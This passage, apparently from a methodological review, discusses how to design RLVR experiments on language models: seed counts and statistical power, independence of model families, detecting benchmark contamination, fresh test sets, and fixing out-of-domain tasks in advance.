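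Most RLVR measurements from 2026 show small differences between runs. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026), the overall averages of three runs were within 0.06 points of each other. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations on coding problems of about 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. The spread can differ between arms. *PRIOR* (2026) ran GRPO from two versions of one vision-language model and found standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points in the score pooled from five tests. On one of those tests, the arm with the larger spread had a standard deviation of 3.36 points.

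Differences between runs can be much larger. The four OLMo runs of Mao and colleagues ended between 61.5% and 90.5%. Small published figures may also understate the usual spread. Many of them describe an average over several tests, which varies less than a single score. Researchers also often report repeated runs to show that a result is stable, so unstable recipes may be missing from the literature.

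Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread itself. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that their standard deviation of 4.4 points is compatible with a true value from 2.3 to 27.7. If scores are normally distributed, this range scales in proportion for any standard deviation from three runs. The true value behind the 0.19 in *PRIOR* could therefore be 1.2, in which case the two arms might be equally stable. *DyJR* (2026) gives the same warning about its own three runs per method.

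Evaluation noise makes training runs look more different than they are. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) grouped problems by difficulty, using 32 sampled answers to each, and compared the groupings from models trained with different seeds. The groupings overlapped by 75.1%. Two evaluations of the same model overlapped by only 79.8%, so resampling alone reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between seeds. Scores also vary more on short tests. With five seeds per method, *SD-Search* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125. Evaluating one checkpoint several times shows how much of the spread is sampling noise, which the experimenter can then reduce without further training by sampling more answers per question.

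Reporting a single seed can make an inconsistent result look like a clear gain. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions, using three seeds on AIME problems:

| Seed | Variant minus GRPO, pass@1 (points) | Variant minus GRPO, pass@256 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 42 (main experiment) | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

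The main experiment happened to use the seed with the best results on both measures. That seed alone would suggest a 1-point gain in pass@1, but the other two seeds did not reproduce it. Pass@256 improved with all three seeds.

### How many runs per arm

The required number of runs follows from the size of the effect and the spread between runs. Let σ be the standard deviation of the final score between runs on a fixed test, and Δ the true difference between two arms. With n runs per arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

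$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

The result is significant at the 5% level if the measured difference exceeds z₁ = 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold (80% power), the true difference must lie another z₂ = 0.84 standard errors above it:

$$\Delta = (z_1+z_2)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{2(z_1+z_2)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With σ = 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 2 × 2.80² = 15.7 runs per arm, which rounds up to 16. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99. Halving the difference or doubling σ quadruples the number of runs.

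| Spread between runs, σ (points) | Runs per arm to detect 5 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 99 | 393 |
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 63 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The smallest entries in the table are too low because the formula treats σ as known. A single run per arm gives no estimate of σ. A t-test needs about 6 runs per arm where the table gives 4, and 17 where it gives 16. Testing many tasks requires still more runs, since each test then needs a stricter threshold.

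Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer set out this kind of calculation for reinforcement learning in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018). *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) shows that small groups of runs can mislead. It reports ten training runs of a simulated runner, all with identical settings. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.0016).

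The 5-point spread comes from the language-model experiments in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), an account by one practitioner. Most of the RLVR spreads reported above are smaller, so a study should estimate σ for its own recipe before choosing n. Verma warns against substituting another standard deviation, such as the variation between checkpoints of one run or the error from a finite test. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) shows how much the choice can matter. Its printed intervals are computed by resampling only the test problems. When the variance between two control runs is added, the smallest detectable effect is about 3 points, and the paper makes no claims based on smaller effects.

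The formula also assumes that scores vary symmetrically around an average. In the Greek experiment, two runs had similar scores and the third scored far lower. If one run in three fails like that, an experiment with two runs has a 44% chance of including no failed run, and an experiment with five runs still has a 13% chance. Reporting the score of every run lets readers see such failures, which a mean and standard deviation can hide.

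### What counts as another model family

Many models with different names have the same origin. Hochlehnert and colleagues list 21 open reasoning models from 13 projects, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill, OpenThinker, DeepScaleR and LIMR, all descended from Qwen2.5 models. An effect that appeared in all 21 could still depend on Qwen's pretraining. Testing several sizes of one family shows whether the effect depends on size, but doesn't rule out that it depends on the family.

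For two models to count as independent replications, they should differ in three parts of their history:

- **Pretraining data.** The developers should have built their collections separately. All large collections draw on the web, so independence is a matter of degree, and the most important overlap to check is in material close to the training domain, such as mathematics datasets.
- **Distillation.** Neither model should have trained on the other's outputs, and the two shouldn't share a teacher. A Llama model fine-tuned on Qwen's solutions may have picked up the habits that RLVR amplifies in Qwen.
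- **Mid-training.** Two separately pretrained models can become alike if both developers then add the same task-like data. This stage matters even within one model: Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints with the same 3.5% accuracy whose best runs reached 8.5% and 55% under the same correct rewards.

Developers rarely publish a model's full training history. When it is unknown, researchers should say so and avoid counting the model as an independent replication.

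### A comparison of Qwen and Llama across three domains

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. In one experiment, they trained each model on eight problems and noted when the training reward first reached 99% of its maximum. The gains below, in points, are measured from the start of training to that step. The in-domain test is MATH-500 for mathematics, SCP-Hard (a set of science problems) for science, and a puzzle called Quantum Lock for graphs. The out-of-domain test is SCP-Hard after training on mathematics, and MATH-500 after training on science or graphs.

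| Training domain | Model | Steps | In-domain gain | Out-of-domain gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 | 25.3 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 6.4 | 32.3 |
| Science | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
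| Graph puzzles | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| Graph puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 10.1 | 9.1 |

Scores outside the training domain rose in all eight cases, so the direction of the effect replicated across families. The size of the effect differed between families, with the Qwen models gaining at least 1.8 times as much as the Llama model within each domain.

These gains are measured from the starting model, and there was no random-reward arm whose gain could be subtracted. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved on MATH-500 by 32.1 points after training on mathematics and by 32.3 points after training on science, which suggests that much of its gain had little to do with the subject of training. Learning to put answers where the scoring program reads them would produce similar gains in both cases.

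The comparison also confounds model family with training stage, because the Qwen models were base models while the Llama models had already been instruction-tuned. Rahman and colleagues used instruction-tuned Llama models because the Llama base models didn't follow the required format reliably. The Llama models may therefore have gained less partly because they had less formatting to learn.

The families also differed in how much wrong labels affected them. Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the correct training answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most results stayed close to those with clean labels. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong, while the Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong. On graph puzzles, Qwen also got worse once 50% were wrong, so its advantage over Llama depended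 on the domain.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to pretraining and treat model family as a proxy for it. To test this, they trained the Llama-3.2-3B base model on about 52 billion more tokens of mathematics. They then fine-tuned this model and the original on the same 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning or final solutions only. Finally, they ran RL in three settings, using eight problems, noisy labels, or the model's majority answer as the label. The model with extra mathematics and full reasoning did best in all three settings. The model with extra mathematics but final solutions only failed in two.

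This experiment is stronger evidence about causes than any comparison of Qwen with Llama, because it changes one stage of training at a time within one model. It shows that the weak results aren't a fixed property of Llama. But the extra pretraining wasn't enough by itself, so pretraining is only part of the explanation. The bands in the main plots show variation across sampled answers but not across repeated training runs, so the size of each contrast remains uncertain.

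### Reporting families separately

The average effect across model families may not match the effect in any one of them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied the same fine-tuning recipe to models from three developers and counted the tokens in each model's reasoning. The median fell from 1,788 to 586 for Qwen and from 681 to 638 for NVIDIA's NemotronH, but rose from 396 to 640 for OpenAI's Gpt-OSS. The average change is a decrease of 334 tokens, even though the median for Gpt-OSS rose by 62%.

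A study should give each family its own row, with the score of every arm, the difference between arms, an interval for that difference and the number of runs. If it claims that an effect differs between families, it should also estimate the interaction, which is the effect in one family minus the effect in the other. Showing that the effect is significant in one family but not in the other isn't enough. For example, if the effect is 5 ± 4 points in one family and 3 ± 4 in another, only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 2 ± 5.7 points, which is no evidence that the families differ.

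Interactions are expensive to detect. The estimate combines four averages (two arms in each family) instead of two, so its variance is 4σ²/n and the required number of runs doubles:

$$n_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{4(z_1+z_2)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With σ = 5, showing that two families' effects differ by 5 points takes 32 runs per arm in each family, or 128 runs in all.

Running more seeds measures the effect in each model family more precisely, but it doesn't show that the effect holds for language models in general. Suppose the effects in three families were 8, 1 and 0 points, each measured without error. Their average would be 3 points, but if the three were treated as a random sample of all families, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect across families would run from about −8 to +14. A study of two or three families should therefore name them in its conclusion.

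### What the full design costs

The controls described earlier require four trained arms: correct rewards, random rewards, SFT on the model's own solutions and SFT on a teacher's solutions. The table estimates the compute needed to train them in three model families. Each RL run of Shao and colleagues took about a day on a machine with eight GPUs, so the total number of runs is roughly the number of days needed on one such machine. SFT runs usually need less compute.

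| Difference to detect | Spread between runs, σ | Trained arms | Families | Runs per arm | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 points | 4 | 3 | 99 | 1,188 |
| 5 points | 5 points | 4 | 3 | 16 | 192 |
| 2 points | 1 point | 4 | 3 | 6 | 72 |
| 2 points | 1 point | 2 | 2 | 6 | 24 |

Few groups can afford the designs in the upper rows. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need 11 to 40 seeds per arm to detect their own effects with 90% power, and they could not afford even 11. If journals and conferences required such designs of everyone, only the largest companies could publish on transfer. That is a good reason not to require the full design, but a smaller study can still support a useful claim.

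Each run takes less compute on a smaller model, but more runs may be needed. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the spread at 7 billion parameters was about twice that at 32 billion, so the smaller model would need about four times as many runs. If compute per run is proportional to the number of parameters, the saving almost disappears. The benefit is clearer for groups that couldn't train the large model even once. Small-model results can also fail to hold at larger sizes, as Ren and colleagues found for SFT, so a sensible compromise is to replicate on the small model and add a single pair of runs on a larger one. That pair can reveal a large discrepancy between sizes but can't measure a small one.

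Paired seeds can reduce the number of runs without changing the model. The experimenter gives both arms the same seed, so that they share the order of the problems and other chance events, and analyses the difference within each pair. If s is the standard deviation of those differences, the required number of pairs is

$$n_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2 s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For unrelated runs, s² = 2σ² and the formula gives the same number as before. A correlation of 0.5 between paired runs would halve that number. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a variant of GRPO beat the original by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with three paired seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.17. If the runs were unrelated, the spread within the two arms would imply a standard deviation of 0.76.

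Pairing doesn't always help, since the arms generate different answers after the first update. In the AIME results of *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, pairing reduced the standard deviation of the difference from 3.9 points to 1.1 for pass@256, but raised it from 0.6 to 0.8 for pass@1. A pilot shows whether pairing helps in a given setup. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds for a pilot, which is more than many RLVR studies run in total. A study with a smaller pilot should plan for a larger s than the pilot measures.

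Reducing the spread also reduces the number of runs needed. Verma reports that training with weights stored in 4 bits cut σ to about a third, which lowered the required runs from 56 to about 7. But his earlier claim that this format matched the quality of the standard one did not hold up when re-checked, so using it to reduce the number of runs may also change the result.

The easiest adjustment is to narrow the claim. One run per arm can show that one trained model scored higher than another. Six paired runs in one family can show that a recipe reliably produces a gain of a few points in that family, if the spread is small. The design in the last row of the table, which uses correct and random rewards in two families, can estimate the effect of the correctness signal in each family. If the spread is as assumed, this design has an adequate chance of detecting a 2-point effect in either family,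 but it would miss a 2-point difference between the families about one time in three.

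## Test sets released after the model was trained

The best protection against contamination is a test created after the developer trained the model. More seeds and model families make a result more reliable, but they don't correct for test answers the model has already seen. Every run on one model starts from the same weights, with the same memorised answers, so contamination can produce the same false gain each time.

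### How a memorised answer becomes a gain

Contamination produces false gains when the starting model has memorised answers but doesn't reliably give them. It may begin a different solution, run out of tokens, or put the answer where the scoring program doesn't read it. If the model always gave its memorised answers, contamination would make the starting score too high and the gain too small.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the pretraining data contained 40 of them with solutions. Before training with verifiable rewards, the model gives the memorized answer in half of its attempts at those 40 and solves 30% of the others, for a score of 38%. Training then makes the model give its most common answers more often. It now gives the memorized answers 90% of the time but is no better at the other 60 questions, so the score rises to 54%. On 100 new questions of the same difficulty, the score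 would have stayed at 30%.

Almost any update that makes a model's answers less varied could have this effect. Wu and colleagues examined the numbers in answers that a model trained with random rewards gave to 100 MATH-500 problems. The starting model already gave those numbers consistently high probabilities. They conclude that the starting model had already memorized the answers and mainly had to learn the answer format. If the same thing happened in domain B, it would look like transfer.

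### The partial-prompt test

Wu and colleagues checked whether a model had memorised a test by cutting off the end of each problem and having the model continue the text. The completion rate is the share of problems whose missing part the model reproduces exactly. Answer accuracy is the share of problems where the continuation contains the correct answer.

One problem in MATH-500 is to find how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of the text, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the problem word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question. Skill at mathematics can't explain Qwen's completion, because the text it was given ends before 2²⁴ appears and contains no clue to that number.

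These are the completion rates, in percent, when the models saw the first 60% of each problem:

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 43.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 48.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
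| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen models complete many problems from the older competition tests and none from the two newest ones. This is strong evidence that their training data contained the older problems. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, as did Ren and colleagues, so both groups' results on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 need the same caution as results for Qwen2.5.

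Answer accuracy fits this explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 4 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems when it was given the full text, and 4 when it was given only 40% of the text. On AIME 2025, it answered 5 correctly with the full text and none with 60% or less.

The contrast with Llama-3.1-8B is less informative on this measure. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.4%. But Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.6% correctly when given the complete problems, so it would have scored near zero whether or not it had memorised them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better comparison. It answered 43.6% correctly from the complete problems and 15.0% from the partial ones, keeping about a third of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept three quarters.

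Tu and colleagues repeated the test with 80% of each problem visible. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B-Base each answered 58% to 60% of MATH-500 correctly, but at most one of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. The pattern therefore also holds in a larger Qwen2.5 model.

A low completion rate doesn't prove that the model never saw the test problems. Qwen3-14B, the version that Alibaba trained further for conversation, completed only 7.4% of MATH-500, against 43.6% for its base model. The later training evidently made the model less likely to recite the problems, but it can't have removed them from the pretraining data. Using the chat template also lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answer accuracy on the partial problems, from 53.6% to 20.2%. The experimenter should therefore run the completion test on the base model, without a template. Even then, as Tu and colleagues point out, the test can miss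 problems that the model saw in different words.

One proposal is that every claim about RLVR should include at least one test whose problem text the model can't complete, even when given a long opening portion. Taken literally, this would exclude AIME 2025. Given 80% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest for 5 of the 30 problems and Llama-3.1-8B for 3, probably because the last few words are often easy to guess. Comparing completion rates across several models and several lengths of visible text is more informative than requiring a rate of zero.

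### Tracing memorised answers inside the model

The partial-prompt test shows that a model has seen a problem, but not that training raised the score by making the model recall the answer. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for that link inside versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards (rewards unrelated to good reasoning).

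The first test used perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text. As the Qwen model trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, but its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. The Qwen model was thus becoming more certain of these answers while getting worse at predicting text in general.

Next, Yan and colleagues copied internal values from the trained model into the starting model, one layer at a time, to see which layers were responsible for the improvement. The results pointed to the feed-forward blocks in layers 18 to 20. Earlier research links this part of each layer to stored facts. When they put the starting model's weights back into those blocks of the trained model, accuracy on MATH-500 questions they considered leaked fell from 98% to 86%. The starting model scored 78% on the same questions,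 so restoring those blocks undid 12 of the 20 points gained. On LiveMathBench, accuracy stayed at 70% throughout.

The weak point is how they chose the leaked questions. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but this rule also selects questions on which the model improved for other reasons or got lucky the second time. The starting model's 78% suggests that it could already solve many of these questions. They also treated Minerva as contaminated, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of its 272 problems in Wu and colleagues' partial-prompt test.

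A later experiment in the paper is more convincing because it doesn't treat every improved question as memorised. A detector flagged prompts that looked memorised, and the software halved the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 for those prompts only. Of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly got right, the detector flagged 79, and the model then got 19 wrong. The detector flagged nothing on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. This is good evidence that recall produced some of the gain, at least about 15% of the new correct answers. The true share could be much larger, since the neurons were still partly active.

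### RandomCalculation

Wu and colleagues also built a test whose problems the model can't have memorised. Their generator, RandomCalculation, starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build an expression with i steps, it takes two shorter expressions with i − 1 steps between them and joins them with a random choice of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The full collection has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

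$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \Big(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\Big) + 81^2 \approx 8586.000365$$

Short problems such as 7 × 8 are certainly on the web, but an exact copy of a given five-step problem is very unlikely to be in the training data. Even with only whole numbers, there are more than 10¹⁵ ways to choose its six numbers and five operations.

Because the answers have so many decimals, a reward of 1 for an exact match would almost never occur. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward instead. For a model's answer a and the correct answer b,

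$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big) - 0.5\,\min\!\Big(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\Big)$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, 8585 earns 0.50, and 0 earns nothing.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained separately on five-step and ten-step problems, with 700 problems for training and 300 for testing. The correct-reward arm used the formula above. The other arms used rewards decided by coin toss, inverted rewards, or a reward for matching the model's own most common wrong answer.

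Only correct rewards brought steady improvement. They raised the trained model's average reward above the starting model's best reward in 16 attempts per problem. Inverted rewards made performance collapse. Coin tosses and wrong labels produced small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to learning the format, and these gains faded on the ten-step problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved only with correct rewards, but its average reward after training didn't exceed its best of 16 before training.

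Wu and colleagues argue that this rules out strong mathematical ability as the reason random rewards help Qwen on MATH-500, since random rewards should then have helped on new problems too. Their evidence doesn't fully rule it out, because they trained on arithmetic for the arithmetic test and on ordinary mathematics for MATH-500. Habits that help with word problems may also be less useful for calculations with long decimals. A better experiment would train once on ordinary mathematics and score the same checkpoints on both tests.

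They also compared the model's answers before and after training with random rewards. The wording overlapped much more on MATH-500 (0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on ten-step arithmetic (0.25). They interpret the greater overlap on MATH-500 as recall. This is weak evidence, because a different intermediate result early in a calculation changes most of the numbers after it.

### Three kinds of clean test

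AIME 2025 and the later versions of LiveMathBench contain ordinary mathematics problems with a known publication date. The experimenter has to compare that date with the model's training cutoff. If the developer hasn't disclosed the cutoff, the release date of the weights is a safe substitute, because a model can't have trained on text that appeared after its release. By this rule, AIME 2025 is a clean test for Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in 2024. It doesn't qualify for models released after the competition. These include Qwen3, which came out about two months later, although the partial-prompt test showed no sign of a leak for that model.

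Using a test set released after the model was trained guards only against leaks in the developer's training data. An experimenter who collects new problems for the RLVR or SFT arm may include test problems. If a teacher model writes the SFT solutions, its training cutoff also matters, because a newer teacher may have memorised test answers and pass them on in its solutions. A competition may also reuse an old problem with different numbers, so a problem released after the cutoff may be new only in its wording.

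Test sets released after training are often small. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored slightly higher on AIME 2025 (16.7%) than on AIME 2024 (13.3%). Averaged over 16 random samples, its score was much lower on AIME 2025 (6.9%) than on AIME 2024 (18.3%). Two tests of 30 problems each are too small to show whether the model has an advantage on the older one.

A generator can supply thousands of new problems at any level of difficulty, so training cutoffs and small samples are not an issue. But the problems cover a narrow range of content. Doing well on nested arithmetic is little evidence of skill in geometry or proof, and even less of skill in reading or law. A model may also have practised the same type of problem during pretraining, which would give it an advantage even if it had memorised none of the items. Human writers can cover a wider range of content. *CleanScore* (Opoku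 and Banahene, 2026) reports that GSM1k's new word problems were written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty, and that some model families scored up to 8% lower on them while others scored about the same.

**Open training data.** Some developers, including the Allen Institute for AI, publish their models' training data, so researchers can search it for test questions. Searching it is the only direct way to tell whether an older test leaked. But the search has to suit the test. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2 data for passages that shared at least 40 consecutive words with their documents. The problem about 2²⁴ has fewer than 20 words, so that search would miss an exact copy of it.

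The same study shows why access to the training data matters. Without it, one exposure to one test question would be very hard to detect. The researchers repeated the mid-training stage of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and inserted 7,814 documents, each chosen by coin toss from a matched pair. For documents new to the model, a single exposure made the text measurably more probable on average. But the researchers' planned measure for identifying individual documents found only 3.8% of the inserted ones at a false-alarm rate of 1%, even with an otherwise identical model for comparison.

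Exposure during mid-training also had a lasting effect, with 89% of the average effect remaining after the developer's full post-training recipe, which ends with two stages of RLVR. Researchers therefore can't assume that later training removes a leak, and have to check every training stage for one. The experiment measured the probability of whole documents, not accuracy on test questions, so the 89% may not apply to benchmark scores.

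A search for copies also does not detect familiarity with similar material. Inserting a scientific paper into the training data raised its average log-probability per token by 0.023 compared with its paired paper, but papers that were not inserted gained 0.042 from training on other papers.

### Why a rewritten test isn't a new one

Rewording an old benchmark costs less than writing a new one. *CleanScore* (September 2026) is an audit based on this idea, and it needs only right-or-wrong scores from the model. The auditor writes two new versions of each question, keeping the numbers, the facts and the answer. For question i, let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of the published wording is

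$$D_i = Y_i^{\text{published}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Y_i^{\text{new 1}} + Y_i^{\text{new 2}}\big)$$

The auditor averages the gap between original and reworded questions over the test. A reworded question can be slightly harder than the original for reasons unrelated to memory, so the auditor also writes unpublished questions, rewords them in the same way, and measures the gap on those. The auditor reports an advantage only if the gap on the real test is clearly above zero, and is still clearly above zero after subtracting the gap on the unpublished questions and a margin of 2 points.

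Opoku and Banahene audited five open models, including two from the Qwen2.5 family, on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The average advantage ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and no model met the criterion. This result offers limited reassurance because, in simulations, the criterion detected a real 10-point advantage in only 5% of audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC-Challenge.

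The more important finding comes from leaks they planted themselves. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture that included 100 GSM8K test questions in their published wording. Compared with 100 questions left out of the mixture, the leaked questions gained 25 points more in the published wording and 19 points more in wordings the models had never seen. About 76% of the advantage survived rewording, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. An audit that compares wordings could have detected only the remaining 6 points. For one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, the leak helped slightly more on the new wordings, so the gap that such an audit measures had the wrong sign.

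On ARC-Challenge, the rewrites changed the question but kept the answer options word for word. A planted leak raised one model's score by 49 points on the published wording and 51 on the rewrites, so the audit could not detect it. When the researchers also reworded the options, the leak still raised the score by 24 points.

These percentages come from small models and concentrated leaks, so they may not apply to a question that appeared once in a pretraining collection. They are still a good reason not to count a paraphrased MATH-500 as a fresh test. A new version needs different numbers and a different answer, so that a model no longer earns credit by recalling the old answer. The audit also needs a large test. With 100 questions, it would almost never detect a 10-point advantage, so AIME and LiveMathBench are too small.

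### Tests outside mathematics

Researchers studying transfer have to check their out-of-domain tests for contamination as carefully as their mathematics tests. RLVR on mathematics could make a model give memorised answers to science questions more consistently, and that gain would look like transfer even if the mathematics test were uncontaminated.

Evidence about one benchmark is also weak evidence about another. Even within mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of MATH-500 but almost none of Minerva. Tests such as GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench therefore each need a separate check for every starting model.

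Tu and colleagues ran the partial-prompt test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with short answers. Given 80% of each question, the three Qwen models completed between 12% and 23% exactly, and the Llama model completed 20%. Qwen's advantage on old mathematics problems therefore doesn't reflect a general ability to complete partial text. Any of these models may still have seen some SimpleQA questions, because the similar rates could mean either that the endings are easy to guess or that all the models have seen some of the questions. For ARC-Challenge, the *CleanScore* audit found no advantage, but its rewrites kept the answer options, so it couldn't detect a model that had memorised them.

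The partial-prompt test needs some adaptation in other domains. For multiple-choice questions, the experimenter can show the question and the first option and see whether the model reproduces the rest, since wrong options are hard to guess word for word. For reading comprehension, the experimenter should cut the question short instead of the passage, because a model may know a public text without having seen the questions about it. If the check suggests that the model has seen a test set, the study can replace that set with a newer one from the same domain or report its results separately as a possible measure of recall.

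### What a fresh test leaves open

A gain on new problems can't come from memorised answers, but it may still come from something other than the correctness signal. Mao and colleagues saw random rewards raise scores on synthetic problems, and Wu and colleagues saw small, unstable gains on five-step arithmetic. Yan and colleagues found that spurious rewards slightly raised accuracy on LiveMathBench. Accuracy improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that training changed the output format or brought out an ability the model already had.

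The random-reward arm therefore needs to take the fresh test as well. Scoring both arms on an old and a new test of similar difficulty makes it possible to separate recall from other effects. In these invented examples, all figures are gains in points over the starting model:

| Old test, correct rewards | Old test, random rewards | New test, correct rewards | New test, random rewards | Interpretation |
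|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 | Recall probably explains the random-reward gain, and the correctness signal adds 5 points on both tests |
| 20 | 15 | 20 | 15 | Recall isn't needed to explain the gains, and format or existing habits are more likely |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Correct rewards brought out memorised answers that random rewards did not |

The last row would be the most misleading for a study that uses only an old test. Subtracting the random-reward gain there would suggest that the correctness signal adds 15 points, but its measured effect on the new test is zero.

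The comparison depends on the two tests being about equally hard. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72% on MATH-500 and 7% on LiveMathBench, so a gain only on MATH-500 might mean that the LiveMathBench problems were too hard for the model to improve on. New problems on which the starting model scores between about 30% and 70% leave room for the score to rise or fall.

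## Out-of-domain tasks fixed in advance

Researchers who have found uncontaminated tests still have to choose which to use. If they choose after seeing the scores, they can reach opposite conclusions about transfer from the same trained model, depending on which tests they pick.

### Four scores, two verdicts

The SFT model that Huan and colleagues trained on solutions with thinking passages gained 13.3 points on GPQA-Diamond (science) and 57.9 on ACPBench (planning), but lost 7.8 on LiveCodeBench (coding) and 2.8 on HeadQA (medicine). A paper that reported only two of these tests could reach opposite conclusions from correct numbers, depending on which two it chose. With science and planning, it could report an average gain of 35.6 points and conclude that training on mathematics carries over broadly, while with coding and medicine, it could report an average loss of 5.3 points and conclude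 that the training does harm.

Huan and colleagues published all four scores, so readers can see the disagreement. The average is +15.2 points, but it drops to +0.9 without ACPBench, where the base score is suspect.

Even an honest researcher can select results this way. Researchers who see a loss on a coding test will look for a fault in the test, and most tests have one, but they won't look for one after a gain. Chance alone then produces an apparent effect, as it does when researchers pick the best of many checkpoints. If training changes nothing on 12 tasks and each measured change has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the two best results will average a gain of about 4 points.

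Replication across model families doesn't protect against selection, because researchers can select the families too. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two outlier rules, giving 2,430 versions of one experiment. The measured effect ranged from below 0 to above 1, while people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. By choosing among the versions, a researcher could truthfully report either human-like anchoring in three model families or no anchoring at all.

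### How far a task is from the training

Fixing a list of tasks in advance is of little use if they all resemble the training problems. Huan and colleagues sort their tests into three groups, which is a start, but they put medical exam questions in the same group as programming. It is more informative to grade each task on its subject, its answer format, the skill it needs, and whether a program can check the answer. The table does this for a model trained on competition mathematics problems whose answers are boxed numbers.

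| Task | Subject | Answer format | Main skill | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New competition problems | Same | Same | Same | Program |
| The same problems with answer options | Same | New | Same | Program |
| GPQA-Diamond | New | New (options) | Partly shared (deduction and calculation) | Program |
| LiveCodeBench | New | New (code) | Partly shared (planning several steps) | Program |
| HeadQA | New | New (options) | Mostly new (medical knowledge) | Program |
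| IFEval | New | New (free text) | New (following instructions) | Program |
| Judging whether a report's evidence supports its conclusion | New | New (free text) | Partly shared (finding gaps in an argument) | Raters with a written guide |

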